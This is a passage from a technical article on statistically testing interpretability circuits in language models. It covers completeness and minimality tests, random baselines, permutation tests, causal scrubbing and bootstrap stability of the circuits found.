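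A follow-up experiment avoided selection by using one circuit for each of the 50 prompts. Bias fell by an average of 0.91 logits for the 27 circuits with an NDF above 0.8, compared with 0.32 for the other 23. The first group started with slightly more bias (3.4 logits compared with 3.1), but that difference is too small to explain the gap. The experiment supports NDF as a measure, but it doesn't show that the winning score in a best-of-N search is accurate.

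### Looking for a counterexample

We can also use extreme draws to find faults in a circuit. The circuit {A, C} in the three-component network, for example, is faithful but omits B. Wang and colleagues proposed a completeness criterion in 2022 to catch omissions like this. For every subset K of the circuit, the following gap should be small:

|F(circuit without K) − F(network without K)|

To test a circuit, we remove the same components from it and from the full network, then check that the two still have similar average logit differences, F. If we remove A from both, the circuit {A, C} keeps only C and scores 0, while the network keeps B and C and scores 1. The gap of 1 shows that the circuit is missing something.

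Their minimality criterion checks for unnecessary heads. For each head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of the circuit's other heads for which this difference is large:

|F(circuit without K and v) − F(circuit without K)|

In the full set {A, B, C}, for example, A passes with K = {B}.

A single large gap shows that a circuit is incomplete, but no number of small gaps can prove that it is complete. For minimality, one suitable K is enough to show that a head meets the criterion, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the head fails it.

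### What the IOI searches found

The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, and the completeness test requires two evaluations for each. At ten evaluations per second, testing them all would take 155 days. Wang and colleagues therefore tried only a small number of subsets, chosen in three ways.

They first drew ten subsets at random, then removed whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. Every gap was small, which suggested that the circuit was complete.

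Then they used a greedy search, which starts with an empty K and adds heads one at a time. At each step it draws ten of the circuit's remaining heads at random and adds the one with the largest effect. (In the text, this is the effect on the gap between circuit and network, but the algorithm in the appendix uses the effect on the circuit's own score.) The largest gap in ten runs was 3.09, which is 87% of the full network's usual score of 3.56, so the circuit was clearly incomplete.

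One of the sets the search found contained a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous token heads. Like most of the others, it mixed several classes of head, and Wang and colleagues couldn't easily interpret it. The search showed that the circuit was incomplete but didn't identify what was missing.

The random draws may have missed these failures because they removed too many heads at once. The four greedy sets listed in the paper contain between four and seven heads, while a random subset contains 13 on average. Only 1.4% of all subsets have seven heads or fewer, so ten random draws had about a 14% chance of including at least one subset that small. With around half of the circuit's heads gone, the circuit and the network may both fail, which would make the gap between them small without showing that the circuit is good. A better sampling method would choose the size of K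 first, with every size equally likely, and then choose the heads. About 30% of its draws would have seven heads or fewer.

Random draws can still expose a worse circuit. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler 13-head circuit without the negative and backup name movers. Its score differed from the full network's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so it looks better on faithfulness alone. But when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the network often did much better than the simple circuit. The greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits. The larger circuit is an improvement, but neither is complete. Sampling wasn't necessary for the smaller one, because testing all 8,192 of its subsets would take less than half an hour at ten evaluations per second.

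The minimality search was more successful. For example, it showed that head 0.1 (layer 0, head 1), one of three duplicate token heads, clearly matters. With the other two removed, the circuit scored 1.90. Removing head 0.1 as well lowered the score to 0.60, a drop of 1.30, or 37% of the full network's score.

For each of the 26 heads, Wang and colleagues found a set K that gave a difference of at least 1%. This is weak evidence for some heads. Two backup name movers changed the score by only 0.04, and only after all the other name movers and negative heads were removed. Wang and colleagues had to choose K more carefully for some heads, so selection could partly explain the smallest differences. The criterion also ignores the direction of the change. Removing name mover 9.6 after the other two name movers raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11, although we would expect removing a head that outputs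 the right name to lower it.

### Why finding no violation proves little

The completeness criterion doesn't allow any subset to have a large gap. If ten random subsets all have small gaps, though, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of subsets have large ones. For the IOI circuit, that could still be 17 million subsets. After 299 draws without a large gap, the limit would fall to 1%, or about 670,000 subsets.

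A greedy search that finds nothing isn't proof either, because it adds one head at a time and can miss a pair of heads that causes a large gap only when both are removed.

Later tests of completeness often check even fewer subsets. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) compares circuits using only the case in which K is the whole circuit. It removes the circuit and measures how much worse the rest of the model performs. The paper finds that standard searches only partly recover combinations in which either of two components is enough to produce a result. Removing one of these components would have no effect, but restoring one in a corrupted run would. The paper therefore combines the usual test, which corrupts parts of a normal run, with one that restores parts of a corrupted run. The combined method found more complete circuits, but this doesn't show that they would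 pass a test of every subset.

### Searching for the worst prompts

A researcher can also keep the circuit fixed and search for prompts on which it fails. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) did this for three published circuits. For each circuit, it paired each of 1,000 original prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's on the resulting million pairs.

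| Task | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Comparing years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

This was a harder test than usual because the corrupted sentence could differ in place and object as well as names. The IOI circuit did poorly even on average. Its worst failures often involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that heads outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

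The worst cases for comparing years were less serious. They occurred when the original prompt had a late year such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, and the corrupted prompt had the year 01, which allows almost any. Even in the ten worst pairs, the circuit and the model had the same most likely answer.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculate how many prompts such a search needs. With 59 independent draws, there is a 95% chance that the largest divergence is at or above the true 95th percentile. If even the largest is acceptable, we can be fairly confident that the circuit is acceptable on at least 95% of prompts, but the remaining 5% could be arbitrarily bad. Their million pairs count for far fewer than a million independent draws, because they reuse the same 2,000 prompts. The IOI sentences also contain only eight different objects, so drawing more of them wouldn't show how the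 circuit handles a ninth.

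## Is the circuit better than a random one?

A circuit's faithfulness score means little unless we know how other circuits score. In the three-component network from earlier, {A, C} and {B, C} both reproduce the behaviour perfectly, so picking two components at random would give a faithful circuit two times in three.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned this comparison into a set of statistical tests and applied them to six known circuits. Two are in tiny transformers compiled from known programs, one that reverses a sequence and one that calculates the proportion of characters that are "x". The other four are in trained models. The circuits for IOI and for comparing years are in GPT-2 small, and those for continuing repeated patterns ("induction") and completing Python documentation ("docstring") are in much smaller transformers.

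### Beating random circuits

The sufficiency test compares the candidate with a reference distribution, a population of random circuits. It starts from a sceptical assumption, the null hypothesis, that the candidate is more faithful than at most 90% of them. The test then works as follows:

1. Start with an empty circuit and add a path from input to output, found by a random walk through the graph. Repeat until the circuit has the required number of edges.
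2. Build 100 random circuits this way and measure the faithfulness of each.
3. Count how many of them the candidate beats.
4. Calculate the chance of at least that many wins if each comparison had a 90% chance of success. If it is below 5%, reject the null hypothesis.

Ninety wins out of 100 aren't enough, because a candidate that beats exactly 90% of random circuits would get about that many. The chance of 95 or more wins is 5.8%, and the chance of 96 or more is 2.4%, so the candidate must win at least 96 comparisons. Stronger claims need more random circuits:

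| Claim, with 95% confidence | Random circuits tested | Wins needed |
|---|---|---|
| Beats 90% of random circuits | 100 | 96 |
| Beats 95% | 100 | 99 |
| Beats 99% | 299 | 299 |
| Beats 99.9% | about 3,000 | all of them |

Even if a circuit beats all 100 random circuits, the test can't support a claim that it beats more than 97% of the reference distribution. The test can also miss good circuits. A circuit that beats 95% of the reference distribution has only a 44% chance of winning at least 96 of 100 comparisons.

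The random circuits can be larger than the candidate, which makes the test harder to pass. The IOI and years circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the edges. These results are hard to attribute to luck, especially for the IOI and years circuits, which contain a small fraction of GPT-2's edges.

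### Weak and strong opponents

Random circuits of the same size as the candidate are easy to beat. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and all 75 ranked at the top. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched four models for circuits that handle the difference between living and non-living things. At the size where each circuit first reached 85% faithfulness, it scored 86 to 94 percentage points higher than random edges, so the random edges reproduced almost none of the behaviour.

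This is expected because, if we keep 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges at random, any particular route of three edges survives only about once in 34,000 draws. Beating such circuits shows that the candidate isn't an arbitrary collection of edges, but nearly every search method would find a circuit that passes, so the test can't distinguish a good circuit from a mediocre one.

Random sets of components are more likely to match the circuit when the network is small. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a network with 16 attention heads that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Its six-head circuit scored 0.953 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets 0.5. Of 200 random sets of six heads, eight did at least as well. This sample is enough to claim that the circuit beats 90% of such sets, but not 95%. About 320 of the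 8,008 possible sets are probably at least as good as the circuit. Testing them all would take 40 times as many evaluations and give the circuit's exact rank.

The same experiment shows why it's better to count how many random sets the circuit beats than to measure its distance from their average. The random sets averaged 0.869 with a standard deviation of 0.125, so the circuit was only 0.67 standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, that would put it at the 75th percentile, but it was actually at the 96th.

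A single random control can be misleading. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) ablated a random set of heads in Pythia 1B, with the same number in each layer as the set under study. The measured rate rose from 4% to 36%, which suggested that ablating almost any heads would have a large effect. Eight more random sets gave an average of 8%, and none exceeded 28.3%. In OLMo 1B, the original control was typical.

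Another problem is that some large random circuits contain the candidate. If we keep each of GPT-2 small's heads with 90% probability, the circuit includes all 26 IOI heads 6% of the time, as calculated earlier. We would expect those circuits to be about as faithful as the candidate, so it would be unreasonable to require the candidate to beat more than 94% of the reference distribution. Shi and colleagues suggest adjusting the target this way.

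The overlap between the random circuits and the candidate also leads to a prediction. If the candidate contains everything that matters, a random circuit should match the candidate's faithfulness only when it contains the whole candidate. The induction circuit came closer to this pattern than the docstring circuit, although the two had looked similar in the sufficiency test.

We can also check whether the circuits are more stable than random ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* measured how much IOI circuits changed when the researcher made different but defensible choices, such as using another score or form of ablation. At a fixed circuit size, the instability was 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits. The searches clearly find some real structure in the model, but the circuits still vary a great deal with these choices.

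### Removing the candidate

The partial necessity test removes the candidate circuit and checks whether this does more damage than removing a random circuit. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits were drawn from edges outside the candidate. The docstring circuit failed when the random circuits could be drawn from anywhere in the model.

Shi and colleagues then made the random circuits larger and found that, for the IOI and year-comparison tasks, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the candidate circuit. This happened with patching but not with zero ablation. Patching every component gives the model's output on the corrupted prompt, which doesn't strongly favour either name. Patching only the circuit leaves a mixture of real and corrupted signals, which can push the output further from its original value. Damage from removal alone is therefore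 a poor measure of a circuit's quality.

### Unnecessary edges

The minimality test looks for edges that the circuit doesn't need. Removing an edge nearly always changes the score slightly, so we need to know how large a change removing a useless edge would cause. To estimate this, Shi and colleagues create inflated circuits by adding a random path to the candidate. They then remove one of the added edges and record the average absolute change in the score. They did this 10,000 times for each of the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 times for each of the others.

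They then remove each of the candidate's own edges in turn. The null hypothesis is that the edge matters more than 90% of the added edges do. If they reject this, they count the edge as unnecessary, and the circuit fails if it has even one such edge.

If every edge in a 1,000-edge circuit were exactly on the borderline, testing each at the 5% level would wrongly flag about 50 of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here to 0.005%, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. Kramár and colleagues' check for missed components needed no correction because every component had to pass, whereas here a single failure decides the result.

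With 10,000 added edges for comparison, the correction changes little. An edge counts as unnecessary if its effect is larger than those of fewer than about 8,880 added edges, instead of about 8,950 without the correction. The 90% requirement matters far more, since an edge with a larger effect than 85% of the added ones would still fail. Bonferroni is also conservative, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists multiple-testing methods for validating circuits among the tools statisticians could still develop.

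The test assumes that the added paths are useless. This is doubtful for IOI, because Wang and colleagues' own search showed their circuit was incomplete. A random path might restore something missing, which would make the circuit's real edges look less important by comparison.

Testing one edge at a time can also make an edge look unimportant because another edge backs it up, as in earlier examples. To see how many edges could be removed together, Shi and colleagues removed them cumulatively, starting with the least important. They could remove about 50% of the years circuit's edges with no loss of faithfulness, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges with little change, so both circuits do contain many unnecessary edges. The IOI circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as they removed edges, perhaps because some of its heads work against the right answer.

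### Does the circuit match the network?

The equivalence test measures how often the circuit scores higher than the full network. If the two are equally good, each should win on about half of the prompts. The null hypothesis is that the circuit's true win rate is between 40% and 60%.

The circuits from trained models were far outside this range. The IOI circuit did better on 24% of prompts, the docstring circuit on 10%, the year-comparison circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%. But the test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that is always slightly worse fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest passes.

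Here a circuit passes if the data don't reject the null hypothesis, so too few prompts make it easier to pass. With ten prompts, a circuit would fail only if it won at most once or at least nine times. A circuit with a true winning rate of 24%, like the IOI circuit, would pass almost three times in four. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss a real difference.

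### Shuffling the scores

The independence test is a permutation test, unrelated to the patching test of the same name described earlier. We remove the candidate and score the rest of the network on each prompt. If the candidate alone produces the behaviour, these scores should be unrelated to the full network's scores. If the two still rise and fall together, the rest of the network probably retains some information about the task.

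Ordinary correlation can miss curved relationships, so Shi and colleagues use the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). For every pair of prompts, we measure how similar the full network's two scores are, and separately how similar the remainder's two scores are. HSIC is high if the same pairs tend to be similar on both measures. A standard way to estimate it from n prompts is:

HSIC = (1/n²) Σ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of prompts i and j

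Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of the full network's scores on prompts i and j, and Lᵢⱼ is the similarity of the remainder's scores on the same prompts. Both matrices are adjusted so that every row and column averages zero.

Suppose there are eight prompts. The full network scores 4 on each of the first four and 2 on each of the others, while the remainder scores 1 on each of the first four and 0 on each of the others. For simplicity, let the similarity be 1 if two scores are equal and 0 if they differ.

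1. Calculate HSIC for the real scores, which gives 0.25.
2. Shuffle the full network's scores across the prompts, leaving the remainder's in place. One shuffle might give 4, 4, 2, 4, 2, 2, 4, 2.
3. Recalculate HSIC. This shuffle gives 0.0625.
4. Repeat many times, and find the fraction of shuffles with an HSIC at least as high as the real one. This fraction is the p-value.

With only eight prompts, we can list every possible arrangement:

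| Number of 4s on the first four prompts | Arrangements | HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 36 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.0625 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

Two of the 70 arrangements match the real value, including the complete reversal, which is also a perfect relationship. The p-value is therefore 2.9%. This is below 5%, so we reject independence, and the circuit fails.

With more prompts, there are too many arrangements to list, so we draw shuffles at random. Shi and colleagues divide the number of shuffles that beat the real value, k, by the number of shuffles, B. The p-value is then zero if no shuffle beats the real value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends (1 + k)/(B + 1) instead for tests based on random draws. This counts the real result as one of the outcomes, so 99 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1%.

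A circuit can pass this test without being necessary. If the remainder gave "Mary" a higher score by exactly the same amount on every prompt, its scores would be unrelated to the full network's, but it could still do the task.

### Results for six circuits

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: reversing a sequence | pass | pass (1.000) | pass |
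| Compiled: proportion of "x" | pass | pass (1.000) | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass (0.669) | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail (0.01) | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail (0.01) | fail |
| Comparing years | fail | fail (0.000) | fail |

The caption of the original table defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, which would reverse the meaning of some of these results. The paper's text and appendix clearly show that a circuit passes the independence test when the null hypothesis is not rejected. The docstring circuit's pass on minimality is also uncertain, because the main text reports it but the appendix counts only the induction and compiled circuits as minimal. The appendix also puts fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges above the reference level.

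Shi and colleagues treat the success of the compiled circuits as support for their tests, but only the minimality test provides much support. They couldn't apply the equivalence test to these circuits because the circuit and the network always tie. The independence test was probably just as uninformative, because a compiled network that always gives the right answer has the same score on every prompt, and a constant score is independent of any other variable.

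The failures on IOI and comparing years are more convincing, because the cumulative removals confirm that both circuits have more edges than they need. These circuits are much better than random ones, but neither is a complete and minimal account of the behaviour.

### Searching a network with nothing to find

A search method chooses its circuit from a huge number of candidates, which gives that circuit an unfair advantage over one drawn at random. The chosen circuit might score higher than random circuits even in a network that has learned nothing. A fairer comparison is with the best circuit the same search can find in such a network.

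*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes this kind of comparison for interpretability methods in general. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photos of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "active" regions because it tested many locations without correcting for multiple comparisons.

To apply this to circuits, we randomise the network's weights, run the whole search again, and record how faithful the circuit it finds is to the randomised network. We repeat this B times and calculate the p-value with the same formula as before, where k is now the number of randomised networks whose circuits do at least as well as the real one. Twenty randomised networks are enough for a p-value just below 5%. At the speeds measured earlier for GPT-2 small, 20 searches would take seven minutes with EAP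 but 15 hours with Edge Pruning.

The paper's experiments test probes instead of circuits. A probe is a small model trained to read information from a network's internal activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights, because much of the information was apparently available from the words themselves.

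Circuit searches may not be equally prone to this, but Conmy and colleagues found that subnetwork probing had some success at finding circuits in a model with shuffled weights. Comparing against a fully randomised model is also a fairly weak test. The paper suggests other comparisons, such as randomising only one block of the network, to test whether the circuit depends on that block, or using a partly trained version, to test whether it depends on later training.

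No reference distribution can show which of two equally good circuits is right. In the paper's example, components A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The circuits {A} and {B} are both perfectly faithful and minimal, but each omits a component that can affect the output. If we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but {B} alone predicts 0. Only {A, B} predicts the output correctly for every such change.

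### Testing what each part does

The tests so far check which components matter, but a researcher usually also has a theory about what those components compute. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test the whole theory.

Suppose a network takes three numbers and reports whether the first or second is above 3. Our hypothesis is that A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines their answers, and C is irrelevant. If this is right, we should be able to replace many of the network's internal values without affecting its performance. On the input (5, 6, 7), we can make these replacements together:

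- Replace C's output with its value on any random input.
- Replace A's output with its value on another input whose first number is above 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
- Replace B's output with its value on another input whose second number is above 3, such as (1, 9, 2).

The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes every replacement that the hypothesis allows. It also replaces the irrelevant inputs to each component, so everything A receives except the first number comes from a random input. If the network still performs as well, the test hasn't refuted the hypothesis. An ordinary patching test of a circuit replaces only the components outside it, so it can't detect a wrong hypothesis about those inside.

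Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. They measured performance on a scale where the intact model gets 100% and shuffling the correct answers gives 0%. Two partial versions of their hypothesis recovered 88% and 84%. The full version, which made more specific claims and combined values from up to 51 inputs, recovered 72%.

They also tested the usual account of induction heads, that the head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. This mechanism is real, but it recovered only 35% of the performance in a two-layer model. Letting the head compare three consecutive tokens, along with some other changes, raised the figure to 86%.

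A high score still doesn't prove a hypothesis is right. If two properties always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which one a component detects. A hypothesis can also score too well if it leaves out components that hurt performance, such as the negative name movers in IOI, because scrambling them can make the model better at the task. Redwood Research suggest letting an opponent add details to the hypothesis to see whether the score changes.

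Few researchers have adopted the method. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, one of its creators, said this was partly because it takes effort to implement and partly because it makes explanations look bad. He thinks the explanations are in fact bad, and he concluded that faithful explanations of realistic models were probably out of reach. His team stopped working on interpretability. Another researcher replied that the method had been useful on small models, where an explanation of how a model does modular arithmetic had held up well.

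### Changing the wording but not the meaning

A circuit might pass all these tests because of a superficial feature of the prompts, such as their language. *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) proposes accepting a circuit only if it works across prompts with the same meaning but different wording.

One of the proposed tasks is translation into French, where the model may have to choose between masculine, feminine and gender-inclusive words. The source sentences are in English, German and Spanish, and the score measures the model's preference for inclusive words. A good circuit should meet four conditions:

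| Intervention | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Remove the circuit | The preference falls |
| Patch the circuit from a sentence that requires a different gender | The preference changes in the predicted direction |
| Patch the circuit from a sentence with the same meaning in another language | Little changes |
| Patch only the components that identify the language | Little changes |

The triangulation score is the fraction of interventions that give the expected result. The circuit has to reach the required score in each language separately, because the average could be 0.9 even if one language scored 0.76 and the other two scored 0.97.

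Long runs the same tests on placebo circuits, which are either random or trained to predict something irrelevant, such as the language. Long then sets the required score so that only a small fraction of placebos, such as 5%, would pass. Circuits trained on an irrelevant feature are a better comparison than random edges because they carry information, even though it is irrelevant to the behaviour.

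Requiring the same components for every wording would be too strict. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits vary with the prompt's format, and Wu and colleagues found different circuits for different sentence templates. Long therefore allows a separate circuit for each language, provided that all the circuits respond to the interventions in the same way. Patching between circuits requires a learned translation from one circuit's activations to the other's, which Long fits on separate data.

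The paper sets out this procedure and a plan for testing it on several models, but reports no results. The procedure's success would depend heavily on the quality of the translations. If a translation subtly changes the meaning, the test could reject a good circuit, and if a language model checks the translations, it may make the same mistakes as the model under study.

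## Would another sample of prompts give the same circuit?

Most circuit searches score each component on every prompt in a sample and average the scores. With different prompts, the averages would differ slightly, and the circuit might too. A circuit is therefore an estimate with sampling error.

If a component's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of σ, its average over N prompts has a typical error of σ/√N. The coefficient of variation (CV) is σ divided by the size of the average effect, so with a CV of 0.5 and 100 prompts, the typical error is 5% of the average effect. The search then ranks the components and cuts off the list somewhere. Components near the cutoff often have almost equal scores, so a 5% error could change the order of many of them.

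### Redrawing the prompts

The most direct way to measure sampling error is to collect several new sets of prompts and repeat the search on each. If new prompts are scarce, researchers can use the bootstrap, which treats the original sample as a stand-in for all possible prompts:

1. Draw N prompts at random from the original N, with replacement. Some prompts will appear more than once, and about 37% won't appear at all.
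2. Rerun the whole search on the new set.
3. Repeat, for example 100 times.
4. Measure how much the resulting circuits overlap.

Checking this takes little extra computation for EAP and EAP-IG. An edge's score is the average of its scores on individual prompts, so a researcher can save the individual scores and average them again for each new set. Learned masks are trained on all the prompts together, so each repeat needs a new training run. At 46 minutes each, 100 runs of Edge Pruning would take more than three days.

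The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

Two circuits of 500 edges that share 400 have a Jaccard index of 400/600, or 0.67. Two random sets of 500 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would share about 8, for an index of 0.008. Chance overlap rises with circuit size, so two random sets of 6,000 edges would share about 1,100, for an index of 0.10. A difference in size also limits the index. For circuits of 16 and 28 edges, it can't exceed 0.57, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

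### How much do the circuits change?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this for EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, year comparison and subject-verb agreement. They changed the prompts by bootstrapping, generating new datasets or paraphrasing. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

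| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Comparing years | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Comparing years | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |
| Verb agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
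| Verb agreement | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |

All of these values are far above chance, but many are low for a method meant to find the mechanism behind a behaviour. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.34 share only about half of their edges.

The bootstrap gave lower overlap than entirely new datasets, which is odd because the bootstrap is meant to imitate new data. This is probably because the two experiments started from different prompts. For IOI on Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits disagreed with the full model's answer on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment but on only 15% with new datasets, a bigger difference than redrawing the same kind of prompt should make.

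The circuits were also very small, most with fewer than 35 edges after pruning. The search started with the 30 highest-scoring edges and added more only until some path connected the input to the output, without requiring the circuit to be faithful. The perfect overlap for verb agreement in GPT-2 small is probably due to a circuit with just one edge, which must run straight from input to output. The table is therefore better evidence about the top of EAP-IG's ranking than about the stability of circuits with hundreds of edges.

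A stable circuit isn't necessarily a good one. When Méloux and colleagues replaced the usual corrupted prompts with random noise, large amounts of noise gave more consistent circuits, but those circuits performed poorly.

### How a search amplifies the noise

Some of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of ablating each edge of GPT-2 small on individual prompts and found a typical CV of about 0.5. EAP's gradient-based estimates of the same effects had a CV of more than 1. Doubling the CV quadruples the number of prompts needed for the same relative accuracy.

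Selecting the edges can increase the differences further. If a head's only remaining route to the output is an edge that just misses the cutoff, pruning also removes every edge into that head. A small change in one edge's score can therefore add or remove several edges.

Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the variation with a more accurate score. EAP-IG multiplies an edge's total change between the corrupted and original prompts by the average slope along the way. This can be misleading if the edge changes most where the slope is small. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies the slope at each step by the edge's change in that step, then adds the results.

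For example, suppose we move from one prompt to the other in three steps. Edge 1 changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, with slopes of 1, 0 and 1, so it really contributes 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. Edge 2 changes by 1 with a slope of 1/3 at each step, so it contributes 1.

| Edge | True contribution | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In an example from the paper's proof, EAP-IG puts the edges in the wrong order. An error there makes both scores three times as large as they should be, but doesn't change their order. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always orders edges correctly when their effects are additive. The effects aren't additive in a real transformer, and the proof doesn't address sampling error.

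The CEAP paper tested this by drawing four separate samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and comparing the resulting circuits. It repeated the test for each sentence template on three tasks and four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The abstract claims that CEAP can "substantially lessen" the variation, but the results section describes the overlap between CEAP's circuits as higher than EAP-IG's or "at least on par". The paper shows the gains only as curves, without an average figure. CEAP's circuits weren't consistently more faithful, so its benefit seems modest and seems to depend on the task.

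### Changing the ablation or the metric

Even with the same prompts, different settings can produce different circuits. Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on the instruction-tuned Llama model with several forms of ablation. We can work out the number of shared edges from the circuit sizes and Jaccard indices they report:

- For comparing years, patching gave 16 edges and mean ablation gave 28, including all 16. Using a separate mean for each token position gave 33 edges, only 14 of which were among the 28.
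- For verb agreement, patching gave 25 edges and mean ablation gave 24 of the same ones.
- For IOI, patching gave seven edges and the position-specific mean gave six. Only two were the same.

Patching and mean ablation gave identical 20-edge circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small. Changing the ablation method may leave the circuit the same in one model but not in another, so researchers need to check each time.

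The accuracy of the circuits wouldn't have revealed these differences. The patching and mean-ablation circuits for comparing years gave different answers from the model on 20% and 19% of prompts, although one had nearly twice as many edges. On IOI, taking the median of each edge's scores instead of their sum also replaced five of the seven edges, but the error rate stayed at 69%.

The choice of metric matters too. ACDC recovered the published IOI circuit much better with KL divergence than with the logit difference. But Wu and colleagues could not always use KL divergence, because Pythia-160M gave some tokens probabilities so small that the computer rounded them to zero, which made the divergence infinite. Where they could use it, it led to the same general conclusions as their other metrics.

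### Different wording, different circuits

To study the effect of wording, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

This split may not contradict the high overlap for paraphrases in the earlier table, because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts. They also didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement task, where Wu and colleagues found the split.

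In one example, Wu and colleagues swapped the circuits for two prompts. The score was the probability of the right verb form minus the probability of the wrong one.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The circuit from the second prompt worked fairly well on the first, but the circuit from the first made the model prefer the wrong verb form on the second. The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared about 164, a Jaccard index of 0.13. This overlap is small, though ten times what we would expect by chance. This single pair was chosen to illustrate the problem, so we can't infer from it how often such reversals happen.

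Wu and colleagues also tested whether a model with fewer connections would use one circuit for all templates. They compared an ordinary model trained on code with a similar but sparse one, in which only 3.7 million of 110 million weights were nonzero. The models had to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark in the first task and continue Python code after "else" or "elif" in the second. Average overlap between templates was no higher in the sparse model. On the first task it was 0.31, compared with 0.37 in the ordinary model, and on the second it was 0.39 in both.

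They describe these overlaps as low. Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's edges, so random sets of that size would have an index of only 0.03. The templates' circuits clearly share many edges, but the model may use some of these for almost everything, so the overlap between different tasks is a better baseline than chance. In models with even fewer nonzero weights, the overlap between templates rose, but so did the overlap between tasks, so the rise isn't good evidence that the templates share a single method.

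Wu and colleagues write in their conference abstract that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task is impossible, because the task can appear in countless templates. In the full paper, they say more cautiously that this "may be an unattainable goal". Their results give some reason for optimism, because the 15 sentence patterns for verb agreement produced only two clear groups of circuits. If new patterns usually fell into existing groups, a researcher could describe the task with a few circuits. Other tasks may not divide so neatly. When Wu and colleagues grouped the year-comparison prompts by the decade of the first year, the circuits for nine of the ten decades changed gradually from one decade to the next.

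### Noise or a real difference?

Averaging over more prompts reduces random error, but it can hide real differences in how the model works on different prompts. Suppose a version of the three-component network uses A and C on half of its prompts, and B and C on the other half. Ablating A stops the behaviour only on the first half, so A's average effect is about 0.5. B's is also about 0.5, and C's is 1.

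A search for the two most important components will always choose C. It will also choose A if the sample contains more prompts of the first kind, and B if it contains more of the second. Repeated samples will therefore give {A, C} about half the time and {B, C} the other half, with an average Jaccard index of about 0.67 between circuits. Using more prompts won't raise this average, although it looks like the result of ordinary sampling error. Either circuit fails on half of the prompts.

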